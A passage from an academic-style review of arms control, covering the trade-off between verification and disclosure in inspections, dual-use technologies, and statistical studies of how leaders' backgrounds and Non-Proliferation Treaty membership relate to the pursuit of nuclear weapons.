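Iraq had good reason to obstruct weapons inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors were supposed to confirm that it had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension on its own. It had learned of much that Iraq was concealing only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspections thorough enough to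 settle the question had to include Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office, which was responsible both for concealing weapons programmes and for keeping him alive. Such inspections could endanger Saddam, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all of Iraq's obstruction took place at sites of this kind. On captured recordings, officials discuss with Saddam whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

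The pattern of obstruction is strong evidence that Iraq feared exposure, because by the later years it had no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This claim is less secure because it assumes that Washington wanted to overthrow Saddam largely because of his weapons and would have left him in power once sure he had none.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but governments thought this tolerable. Some ships did exceed the limits, and Downs and colleagues list them as violations. Limits on air and land forces did require inspectors, because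 aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production and conscription gave states a reserve of trained men. Inspection was feasible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919 and both Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to see the "bareness of the cupboard" and doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany.

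This comparison is informative because the same governments, in the same years, agreed to limit one class of weapon and failed to agree on others. They may have had different reasons for wanting each limit. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence that states had singled out offensive weapons and found little, because each government tended to describe the arms it relied on as defensive.

The CIA recognised the trade-off as early as 1951, when it warned that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions because of disputes over inspections. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. Moscow rejected the proposal, and American officials privately doubted they could accept it themselves. The first SALT agreement succeeded in 1972 without inspectors.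 According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites made this possible, and negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see them but not the missiles inside.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but retreated when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American plants. The Soviet Union also built the forbidden SS-20 in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and their first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, which revealed whether the missile was an SS-20 and little else. In the terms of the illustration, the sensor kept *d* high while lowering *k*.

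The Soviet side also changed its mind. In August 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the political members outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new and more accurate estimate of how much inspections would harm Soviet security. But Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power the year before, so the case also fits the view that individual leaders matter. On this evidence, the leadership's beliefs about inspection changed, but those beliefs need not reflect its moral dispositions.

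Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused, and some proposals failed for other reasons. For example, the United States occasionally proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave it with the moral high ground.

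### Technology with civilian uses

The trade-off should also vary with how a technology is used in civilian life. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two properties that matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring states need. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors might learn. In the illustration, a state needs more intrusive inspection to reach *d* = 1/3 when distinguishability is poor, and *k* is larger when integration is high.

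Vaynman and Volpe apply these measures to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, including warships. Many agreements, relying on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
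| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

Nuclear technology shows why states can reach an arms control deal even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they were worried only about nuclear technology. They also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

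Satellites, by contrast, became harder to restrict by agreement. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on space. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. A 1984 Reagan administration report described the trade-off between verification and security, concluding that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures needed to try could pose an unacceptable risk.

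Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites alone do not explain the SALT agreement, because in the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its long-range nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American intelligence analysts could use these differences to tell the two programmes apart in a 1971 estimate. Better satellites and clearer differences between the programmes are both plausible explanations for the agreement, but since both developed over the same years, the SALT case cannot show how much each contributed.

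The table supports the theory, but its 29 episodes provide fewer than 29 independent comparisons. Only five fall in the category where Vaynman and Volpe expect failure, and one of those, biotechnology, produced a treaty, though one with serious verification problems. They also assigned the technology ratings themselves, and they assume that all other influences are equal. They predict that artificial intelligence will be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would make limits on its military uses unverifiable. This prediction rests on two expected ratings, and it would weaken if outsiders found a way to monitor the training of AI models without learning much else. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might instead agree on how to behave with such technologies, accepting that they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

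### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that governments must want a deal before verification becomes the obstacle, and that a leader who seems eager for one invites the other side to demand concessions on other issues. He finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching a deal that no significant faction in Congress opposed. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels are largely about how likely and how dangerous cheating would be. Without the trade-off, negotiators could adopt whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction demanded. That would satisfy opponents who doubt the verification, but not those who dislike the deal itself. Domestic arrangements may also help a state commit itself. Adam and Sekeris (2010), in *Self-Containment*, propose having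 different bodies decide whether to arm and whether to attack, so that a rival has less to fear.

Additional rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a leader with *m* = 2 faces five rivals and gets −2 if she restrains while any of them arms. She needs a 50% chance that all five restrain. If they decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to do so. Punishing a violation is also harder when nobody is sure who committed it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024) examines this problem in its analysis of deterrence against several possible attackers.

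False alarms also narrow the room for agreement. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state, though they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. In the illustration, if inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten and its rival arms in response, deterring cheating requires a *d* of 0.4 instead of 0.33. With *k* = 4, the most the states can tolerate falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Good intentions offer little protection against false alarms. Baliga and Sjöström note that talk can help leaders who are unsure of each other's motives, but it cannot fix a faulty warning system.

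## Statistical studies of leaders and weapons programmes

In a formal model, a leader's conscience can be a single number, the moral cost of arming. Nobody can observe that number directly in a real leader, so political scientists have compared facts about leaders' lives with the weapons their countries pursued. They have good evidence that leaders differ in how readily they pursue such weapons. The studies measure what leaders did before taking office, how much risk they tolerated, where they studied, how they saw their nation, or how much power they held, but none measures virtue.

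### Rebels and risk-takers

In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) asked whether former rebels are more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. They define a rebel as anyone who, before taking office, took part in a violent or nonviolent attempt to overthrow a government. This includes Mao, Castro and de Gaulle, but also Nehru. They expected former rebels to want the bomb. They reasoned that leaders who have fought for national independence may prize it and distrust an ally's promise of protection, and that those who have risked death in a successful rebellion may underestimate the dangers of a nuclear programme, such as sanctions or a preventive attack.

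The main sample has 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, with one observation per leader per year, or 6,949 in all. Leaders were trying to build nuclear weapons in only about 3% of these leader-years. Forty-one leaders from 16 countries tried, and 29 of them were former rebels, although former rebels account for only about 36% of the leader-years.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. Their full model controls for recent civil war, how the leader came to power, democracy, the number of neighbouring states, superpower alliances, civilian nuclear agreements, wealth, trade and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With these controls, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons are about eight times as high for former rebels as for other leaders. The 95% confidence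 interval runs from about three to 23, so the effect is probably large, but its size is very uncertain.

In the model, a former rebel has about a 25% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, and any other leader about 4%. Both figures are higher than the rates in the data, which in the 1980s were 8.4% for rebels and 2.2% for others. This is because the model's figures apply to leaders who have not yet gone a year without a programme, and leaders who go years without one seldom start. The ratio between the model's two percentages, a little over six, is therefore more informative than either one alone.

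Countries that choose former rebels as leaders may already be the ones that want nuclear weapons. To check for this selection effect, Fuhrmann and Horowitz compared leaders of the same country. That cut the sample to 621 observations, but the estimated effect of a rebel past was slightly larger. The effect also remained when they matched rebels with non-rebels in similar circumstances. In their most cautious test, they counted each leader only once, so that Muammar Qaddafi's 31 years of pursuit did not count as 31 separate decisions. A rebel past then multiplied the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by about four instead of eight, with a confidence interval from just over one to about 15.

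The study still rests on few independent decisions. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 29 rebels on the list. The seven French leaders governed in quick succession between 1954 and 1959, after living through the same wartime occupation, and six of them took over a programme that the first had begun. The finding holds without these two countries, but that leaves only 14 others. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also acknowledge that they can't tell why a rebel past matters. Rebellion may have changed these people, which would be an example of formation, or it may have attracted people who already liked risk, which would not.

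Their results are also consistent with the institutional and interest accounts. In the same model, the odds of pursuit are about 60% lower for treaty members and nearly 80% lower for allies of a nuclear-armed superpower, though selection may explain part of both differences. In a further test, alliances appeared to deter other leaders but not former rebels. If so, a leader's past affects how strongly the state's security arrangements restrain that leader.

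Ellen Park tested the role of risk more directly in her dissertation, *Why Do Leaders Matter?*. It covers about 1,700 leaders in office from 1945 to 2000, although Park (2023), in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, gives the number as 1,400. She built an index of each leader's tolerance for risk from age, social and economic background, college major, and military and international experience. Leaders with higher scores were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and her case studies of South Korea and India support this finding.

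Park infers risk tolerance from biography, but the same facts may indicate something else. A leader who studied physics might favour a nuclear programme because he understands it, whatever his attitude to risk. Tolerance for risk is also not a vice, since a leader who gives up a weapon while a rival keeps one is taking a risk too.

### Education abroad

Education is supposed to help form character, so a study of where leaders went to university comes closest to testing the effect of that formation. In *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (2024), Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, including Taku Yukawa, asked whether leaders with a Western higher education were less likely to pursue weapons of mass destruction. They used one observation per leader per year from 1945 to 2000 and controlled for whether the leader had been a rebel, as well as for alliances, neighbours, wealth and type of government. They did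 not count training at a military academy such as West Point as higher education. They left out the leaders of the United States and Britain because study in those countries is one of the influences they measure, and the leaders of France because of its close relationship with the other two.

Matsuura and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learning. Students may absorb the moral attitudes of the people around them, and they may also learn what a weapon does for its owner. Revulsion at chemical and biological weapons is widespread in the West, and a student there would see little benefit from having them. But surveys find that the taboo against nuclear weapons is weaker in countries that possess them, where a student can also see the status and security they seem to bring.

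The results fit this theory. Leaders who had studied anywhere in the West were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons and less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones, and the second effect was stronger. Leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were also less likely to pursue chemical or biological weapons, but they were more likely to pursue nuclear ones. All four results are statistically significant at the 1% level.

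This exception matters for the character account because, if a Western education had made leaders more conscientious in general, one would expect those who studied in the nuclear powers to be more reluctant about both kinds of weapon. It seems more likely that they picked up particular attitudes. A student in London could have come home convinced both that poison gas is barbaric and that great nations have the bomb. Education may still have shaped these leaders, but its effect would depend on what the host society believed. Treaties had put much of that belief about chemical and biological weapons in writing, beginning with the Hague Declaration of 1899 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

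Matsuura and colleagues argue that other explanations cannot easily produce opposite effects for the two kinds of weapon. If studying abroad had simply made leaders more competent at running large projects, for example, it should have helped them with both. That is a good argument against the competence explanation, but it does not rule out selection, because future leaders did not choose their universities at random. Many from India and Pakistan went to Britain because of the colonial connection, and those two countries had reasons of their own to want the bomb. Matsuura and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the analysis with a method designed for rare events, but that does not remove the selection problem.

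The theory also has a timing problem. Matsuura and colleagues mention that Indira Gandhi studied at Oxford, but she was there in the late 1930s, before any country had nuclear weapons, so she could not have learned there what such weapons did for Britain. The theory better fits Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan, who studied in California and at Oxford after 1945. A stronger test would compare people who attended the same universities before and after the host country acquired the bomb.

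Religious upbringing would be another obvious test of formation. Matsuura and colleagues list religious belief among the characteristics that still need systematic study.

### How leaders see their nation

A leader's past may matter because it shapes beliefs about the nation, and Jacques Hymans studies those beliefs directly. In *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he places leaders on two scales by coding their speeches. The first scale is whether they think the nation and its main rival have anything in common. An "oppositional" leader thinks they do not, while a "sportsmanlike" leader sees both as members of some wider community, even if they compete hard. The second is how they think the nation naturally ranks against the rival. A "nationalist" believes it is at least the rival's equal, and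 a "subaltern" believes it ranks below.

He expects oppositional nationalists to want the bomb because they feel both fear and pride. Fear makes the threat seem greater, simplifies the leader's thinking and creates an urge to act quickly. Pride makes the leader confident that the country can build a bomb and handle it safely, and it makes acting alone more attractive than relying on an ally. Other leaders lack at least one of these emotions. An oppositional subaltern is afraid but seeks a superpower's protection. A sportsmanlike nationalist may develop nuclear technology and reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of pride, without wanting a weapon. Foreign governments could easily wrongly conclude that such a leader is preparing to build one.

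Hymans tested the theory on Argentina, Australia, France and India. He judged that all four had the technical capacity, a stronger rival and a well-placed nuclear bureaucracy. All except Australia also aspired to be a regional or great power. The usual explanations therefore predict that nearly all of them would decide to build the bomb, but Hymans found that only France and India did. He concluded that the leaders' ideas of their nation explain the difference better.

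Hymans's sample of four countries is small, and he chose them partly because he could get inside information. Researchers also disagree about what happened in three of them. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) uses two published lists of nuclear programmes, one by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and the other by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. The table compares those lists with the decisions Hymans identifies.

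| Country | Decision to build the bomb, in the identity study | Years of pursuit, Singh and Way | Years of pursuit, Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | None | 1978–1990 | None |
| Australia | None | 1961–1973 | None |
| France | 1954 | 1954–1959 | 1954–1959 |
| India | 1998 | 1964–1987 | 1964–1987 |

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hymans looks for a top leader's decision to acquire a finished weapon, whereas the lists record earlier efforts. The choice of definition affects the test of Hymans's theory. If Singh and Way are right that Australian and Argentine leaders pursued the bomb, the theory holds only if those leaders were oppositional nationalists. The definition also determines which Indian leaders' decisions a researcher has to explain. Both lists count Morarji Desai's years as prime minister as years of pursuit, although he opposed the bomb.

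If Hymans is right, individual leaders matter, but his finding does not support the character account. He writes that oppositional nationalism "is not generally a character trait", because the same person may regard one country as a mortal enemy and another as a respected competitor. He also rejects the idea that oppositional nationalists are crazy and other leaders sensible.

### How much one person decides

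Hymans expects a leader's view of the nation to determine nuclear policy only if the leader has a fair degree of control over the state. Way and Weeks study that control by looking at personalist dictatorships, in which one person dominates the government and neither the army nor a ruling party can act as an independent check. They identify these regimes by combining the answers to eight questions about the ruler's power. These include whether high office depends on his favour, whether he personally controls the security forces, and whether dissenting officers have died, gone to prison or fled into exile. Stalin and Mao count as personalist dictators on this index, but Khrushchev does not, because his party could remove him and eventually did.

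Way and Weeks argue that personalist dictators have a particular reason to want nuclear weapons. These rulers fear both foreign intervention and coups, and a strong army would protect them against the first but make the second more likely. Saddam Hussein, for example, was so worried about a coup that he restricted communication between his senior officers. A nuclear programme avoids this problem because it puts the new military power in the hands of scientists. Personalist dictators also have few colleagues who can object to the cost. North Korea spent heavily on its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

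Way and Weeks use data on up to 195 countries between 1946 and 2009. By Singh and Way's dates for nuclear weapons programmes, personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 7% of the years observed, compared with 2.1% for all other governments. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures are 5.4% and 2.7%. When Way and Weeks control for neighbours, military capabilities and income, and exclude countries with very small economies, the odds of pursuit are about five times as high for personalist regimes as for other governments using the first set of dates, and about six times as high using the second. These estimates are very uncertain, as the 95% intervals implied by their standard errors run from just above one to about 20 for the first set and about 33 for the second.

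Some of the difference arises because personalist regimes spend so long pursuing the bomb. Libya pursued it from 1970 to 2003 without getting it, which adds many years of pursuit but only one start. Way and Weeks therefore also analysed programme starts alone. In their basic model, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year. But the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and the p-values range from 0.023 to 0.089 depending on the model. The evidence that personalist regimes start more programmes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they spend more years on them.

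The finding complicates the choice between the character and institutional accounts, because domestic institutions affect how much a leader's character matters. A personalist ruler can pursue a long and expensive programme without needing the support of a party or army that could block him, so his character, good or bad, should have more effect on policy. Jones and Olken similarly found that individual autocrats affected economic growth more than democratic leaders did. If a country's own institutions divide power, they can restrain a bad leader without any treaty.

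But a lack of constraints cannot explain the whole result. A personalist ruler is also free to refuse a weapon that his generals want, or to give up a programme, as Qaddafi did in 2003. If such rulers were as likely as anyone else to want restraint, removing the constraints would not necessarily have produced more weapons programmes. Way and Weeks suggest that personalist rulers want the bomb more often because they are insecure and because many of them are narcissists who treat the state's achievements as their own, but the study does not measure narcissism. Way and Weeks also note that people with tyrannical personalities often create these regimes in the first place, so the index reflects both the ruler's personality and his position. The question about dead, jailed and exiled officers comes closer to recording vice than anything else in these studies, but Way and Weeks include it as a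 sign of power.

A direct test would compare how much leaders' personal histories matter under personalist rule and elsewhere. Fuhrmann and Horowitz offer partial evidence, since their finding about former rebels holds both when they control for personalist regimes and when they exclude them. A leader's past therefore seems to matter even where others share power. They point out that nuclear weapons programmes are unusually secret and leave much to the leader's discretion, even in democracies. If so, elected leaders may face fewer checks when deciding about nuclear weapons than about taxes.

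### Whether background can stand for character

Someone who favours the character account may reply that background is a fair proxy for character, which researchers cannot test directly in dead leaders. If upbringing, education and service form character, as the account claims, people with different backgrounds should on average differ in character. Crude measures also usually understate an effect, so a strong result should count for more.

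This reply is reasonable only if the measure tracks moral character, and the rebel measure does not seem to. It gives the same score to Nehru, David Ben-Gurion, Stalin and Saddam Hussein, whose moral characters had little in common. A rebel past may even be evidence of good character, since risking death for a political cause shows courage, and a biographer might cite giving something up for a principle as a sign of good character. Yet former rebels pursued the bomb more often. If a rebel past indicates courage, the study suggests that courage makes restraint less likely. A defender of the character account would then have to say which virtues restrain leaders. Concern for strangers is a plausible candidate, but none of these studies measures it.

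If former rebels pursue the bomb more often only because more of them lack scruples, the ratio between the two groups' rates of pursuit cannot exceed the ratio between their shares of unscrupulous leaders, however much those leaders want the bomb. For example, if 60% of rebels and 40% of other leaders lacked scruples, rebels could pursue the bomb at most one and a half times as often. Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that they do so more than six times as often. Scruples alone could explain that gap only if rebels were more than six times as likely to lack them. Even if every rebel lacked scruples, at most about 16% of other leaders could lack them.

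That is hard to believe, so something else about former rebels probably matters, such as their distrust of allies. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be smaller, which would require a less extreme difference. The same reasoning applies to selection. For some unmeasured feature of countries to explain the whole gap, it would have to be more than six times as common where former rebels govern.

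Researchers can avoid proxies by asking experts to rate leaders' personalities. The political scientists Maryann Gallagher and Susan Allen used such ratings of American presidents and found that those who scored higher on excitement-seeking were more likely to use military force. The personality inventory behind the ratings also covers straightforwardness and altruism, which are much closer to virtues than a rebel past or a foreign degree. Other researchers have examined how leaders' histories and beliefs relate to the use of force. Former rebels are more likely to start military disputes and wars, according to research that Fuhrmann and Horowitz cite. Rachel Whitlark studied Kennedy's and Johnson's policies towards China's nuclear programme and found, according to Matsuura and colleagues, that a president's willingness to attack such a programme depends on what he believes would happen if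 nuclear weapons spread.

All of this work concerns conflict rather than the development of arms, and a leader can show restraint in one but not the other. Eisenhower ended the fighting in Korea but also oversaw an enormous expansion of the American nuclear arsenal. Every president after Truman has inherited nuclear weapons, so ratings of their personalities cannot show what kind of person would decline to acquire the first one.

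## Statistical studies of treaties and compliance

Treaty membership is much easier to measure than a leader's character, but its effect is hard to isolate because states choose which treaties to join. Most of the statistical work concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has nearly universal membership and forbids a weapon that many of its members could build.

### What the treaty requires

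The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the five agreed to work towards disarmament and to help the others obtain peaceful nuclear technology. Argentine critics called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed". India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

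The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether members keep this promise through a system of inspections and accounting known as safeguards. Each non-nuclear member must declare its nuclear material and plants to the agency. Inspectors then measure the material and compare the results with the state's accounts to see whether any is missing. These checks do little to uncover undeclared plants. Before 1991, Iraq carried out some of its secret weapons work next to buildings that inspectors visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

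Members may also exempt material from safeguards to fuel naval reactors, and could then divert it to a bomb. On his *Research* page, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow considers this a poor way to get a weapon, because a state that used the exemption would practically be admitting to a weapons programme.

The IAEA cannot punish violators, but it can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, whose members decide how to respond. According to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, the viability of such agreements therefore depends on whether inspectors detect a violation in time and on the response to it.

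### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is associated with less proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reproduces this count and explains why the studies are hard to interpret. Few states have sought the bomb, and they did so in secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. The more serious problem is selection, since a state may have joined the treaty because it already had no interest in nuclear weapons.

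In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Xiaojun Li found this self-selection in the ratification of regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. Among all 109 states eligible to join one, those involved in military conflicts and those with nuclear resources, which had more reason or more ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection using data from 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and used that probability, with other characteristics, to capture its prior attitude to nuclear weapons. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar on these measures, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. In the matched sample, non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear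 weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

This is a reduction of about 84% in the odds. Fuhrmann and Horowitz, who did not try to correct for selection into the treaty, found a reduction of about 60%. The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude much from the gap between them. Still, if selection explained most of the treaty's apparent effect, correcting for it would probably produce a smaller estimate.

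According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu also tested how much bias from an unmeasured influence would reverse their result, and found that it would have to be quite large. By the same arithmetic as for the former rebels, a hidden characteristic could explain the whole difference only if it were nearly six times as common among non-members as among the members matched with them.

Such a large difference is easier to believe here, because the government that decides whether to join also knows whether it wants the weapon and has good reason to hide that interest from others, including researchers. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can settle the question with such data. That seems right. The treaty probably reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but the true reduction could be well below 84%.

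The comparison also estimates only what a state would have done had it stayed outside a treaty that other states had joined. CSIS's ideal experiment would instead compare the actual world with one in which the treaty never existed. Non-members might also have behaved differently in that world. If the treaty made it harder for them to buy nuclear equipment, or more embarrassing to seek a bomb, comparing members with non-members understates its total effect.

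The most informative case for the institutional account is a member whose government changes. CSIS imagines a state that joins and later has new leaders who want the bomb and regret joining. They may find it hard to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to powerful states that might impose sanctions or attack. The treaty would then restrain leaders who neither signed it nor agree with it. But the membership data look the same whether a state's leaders feel trapped by the treaty or are content with it.

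### Allies, sanctions and suppliers

States that join the treaty tend to have other reasons not to build the bomb, such as an alliance with a nuclear-armed superpower. In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's model, such an alliance mattered at least as much as the treaty. An ally that expects American protection has less need for its own weapons, and the United States has often urged such allies to sign, so membership may partly reflect American pressure.

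Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy with helping to keep proliferation slow since 1945. When the United States could not stop a country from getting the bomb, it tried to limit the growth of the arsenal or persuade the country to keep it hidden. They expect this policy to become less effective as American power declines relative to that of its rivals, domestic politics polarises and the country loses legitimacy abroad. If they are right, some restraint that now appears to result from the treaty could weaken even if the treaty does not change.

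Sanctions are difficult to evaluate because a successful threat may never have to be carried out. The governments most afraid of sanctions give up their programmes early or never start them, so sanctions tend to fall on the most determined governments. A study limited to those cases would make sanctions look less effective than they are. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, notes that some efforts against proliferators halted or reversed their programmes but many others backfired.

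Controls on the supply of nuclear technology work differently, because they make the weapon harder to build even for a government that still wants it. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied on the sole condition that India promise to use it peacefully. The following year, seven supplier states began to coordinate their export rules, and they later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A state that abandons a programme because it cannot buy the equipment is not exercising restraint as defined here, though in the data it looks the same as one that could build the bomb and chose not to.

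The technical help promised under the treaty may also make weapons easier to build. Kaplow and Robert Brown studied the IAEA's technical assistance since 1972 and found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the production and processing of reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They argue that the help made a weapons programme cheaper. But a government already planning a bomb would have reason to request this help, so the causation may partly run the other way. A scholar who reviewed Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* nevertheless took from it that the treaty both slowed proliferation and helped more states come within reach of a weapon.

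The balance among these causes has probably shifted. In a 2024 article, Kaplow fitted statistical models of proliferation to one period at a time and tested how well each predicted events in other periods. He found that the factors driving proliferation had changed over the nuclear age. The treaty's average effect from 1970 to 2000 may therefore be a poor guide to its effect now.

### How members react to violations

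The text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has hardly changed since 1968, but compliance has varied. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, explains the variation by what members learn about each other. He supposes that each state will comply as long as it expects at least a certain share of the others to comply, and that this share differs from state to state. At first, a state can estimate how many others will comply only from the design of the agreement, such as the strength of its inspections. It becomes more confident as years pass without violations, and less confident if inspectors discover several secret programmes. If its estimate falls below the share it requires, it starts to cheat too.

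This resembles the spiral of suspicion in Baliga and Sjöström's model, except that here events can also build confidence. It also means that exposing a violation has a drawback. Exposure may deter the next cheat, but everyone else also learns that compliance is lower than they thought. A government that discovers another state's secret programme may therefore prefer to keep quiet about it.

Kaplow later tested the theory on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010. He found that treaty members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when more violations had occurred recently. Japan's deliberations about the bomb over the years also fit the theory, according to *Compliance*, a chapter of his book.

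This test compares members only with other members, so the decision to join cannot explain the result as easily as it could explain Fuhrmann and Lupu's. But violations can spread for reasons that have little to do with confidence in the treaty. A secret programme in Iraq threatens Iran, and Iran might respond with its own programme even if no treaty existed. A new black market in nuclear equipment could tempt several members at about the same time. Violations by distant states that pose no threat would provide a better test of Kaplow's explanation. If members react to those as well, they are probably responding to doubts about the treaty.

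The finding also suggests that leaders' conscience alone doesn't explain every case of restraint. Another country's cheating shouldn't change the mind of a leader who abstains purely out of conscience, but at least some members seem to have kept their promise on condition that others did.

### Wanting the bomb, fearing the price and being found out

A treaty could reduce proliferation by changing what a state wants, by increasing the penalties for cheating, or by giving other states early warning. Researchers cannot separate these effects by counting weapons programmes, because a member that has lost interest in nuclear weapons and a member that wants them but fears sanctions would both be counted as having no programme.

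A researcher would need evidence that a state abstained even when it could cheat safely, or private records of its leaders' reasons, to show that membership changed what the state wanted. Statistics could do more to show whether the risk of punishment mattered. If it did, membership should restrain states most when they depend heavily on trade with countries likely to punish them, and restraint should increase when inspections become stricter. But no more than six members were ever seeking nuclear weapons at the same time, which is too few to divide into many groups.

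Early warning is easier to document because inspectors produce dated reports. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) object to judging the treaty only by how many states sought the bomb, because by that standard every violation inspectors uncover counts as a failure. They divide detection into screening, monitoring and verification. Screening means assessing how likely a state is to cheat, starting with whether it is willing to join. Monitoring is the routine collection of data, and verification includes investigating discrepancies.

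Peh and Park apply this to North Korea, which sought nuclear weapons while a member and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA exposed its violations in the early 1990s, and the evidence supported action at the United Nations and the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The warning gave other governments more than a decade to act, though it could not ensure an effective response. Foreign intelligence services might have discovered the programme anyway, but a government can cite an inspector's report in public without revealing its own spies or satellites.

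Screening also means that selection can be useful. Kaplow argues in another paper that even treaties that attract only already restrained states can affect events, because other governments can infer a state's preferences from its memberships, taken together, and concentrate their attention on the states that stay out. An estimate that removed selection entirely would leave out this benefit.

### When rivals sign

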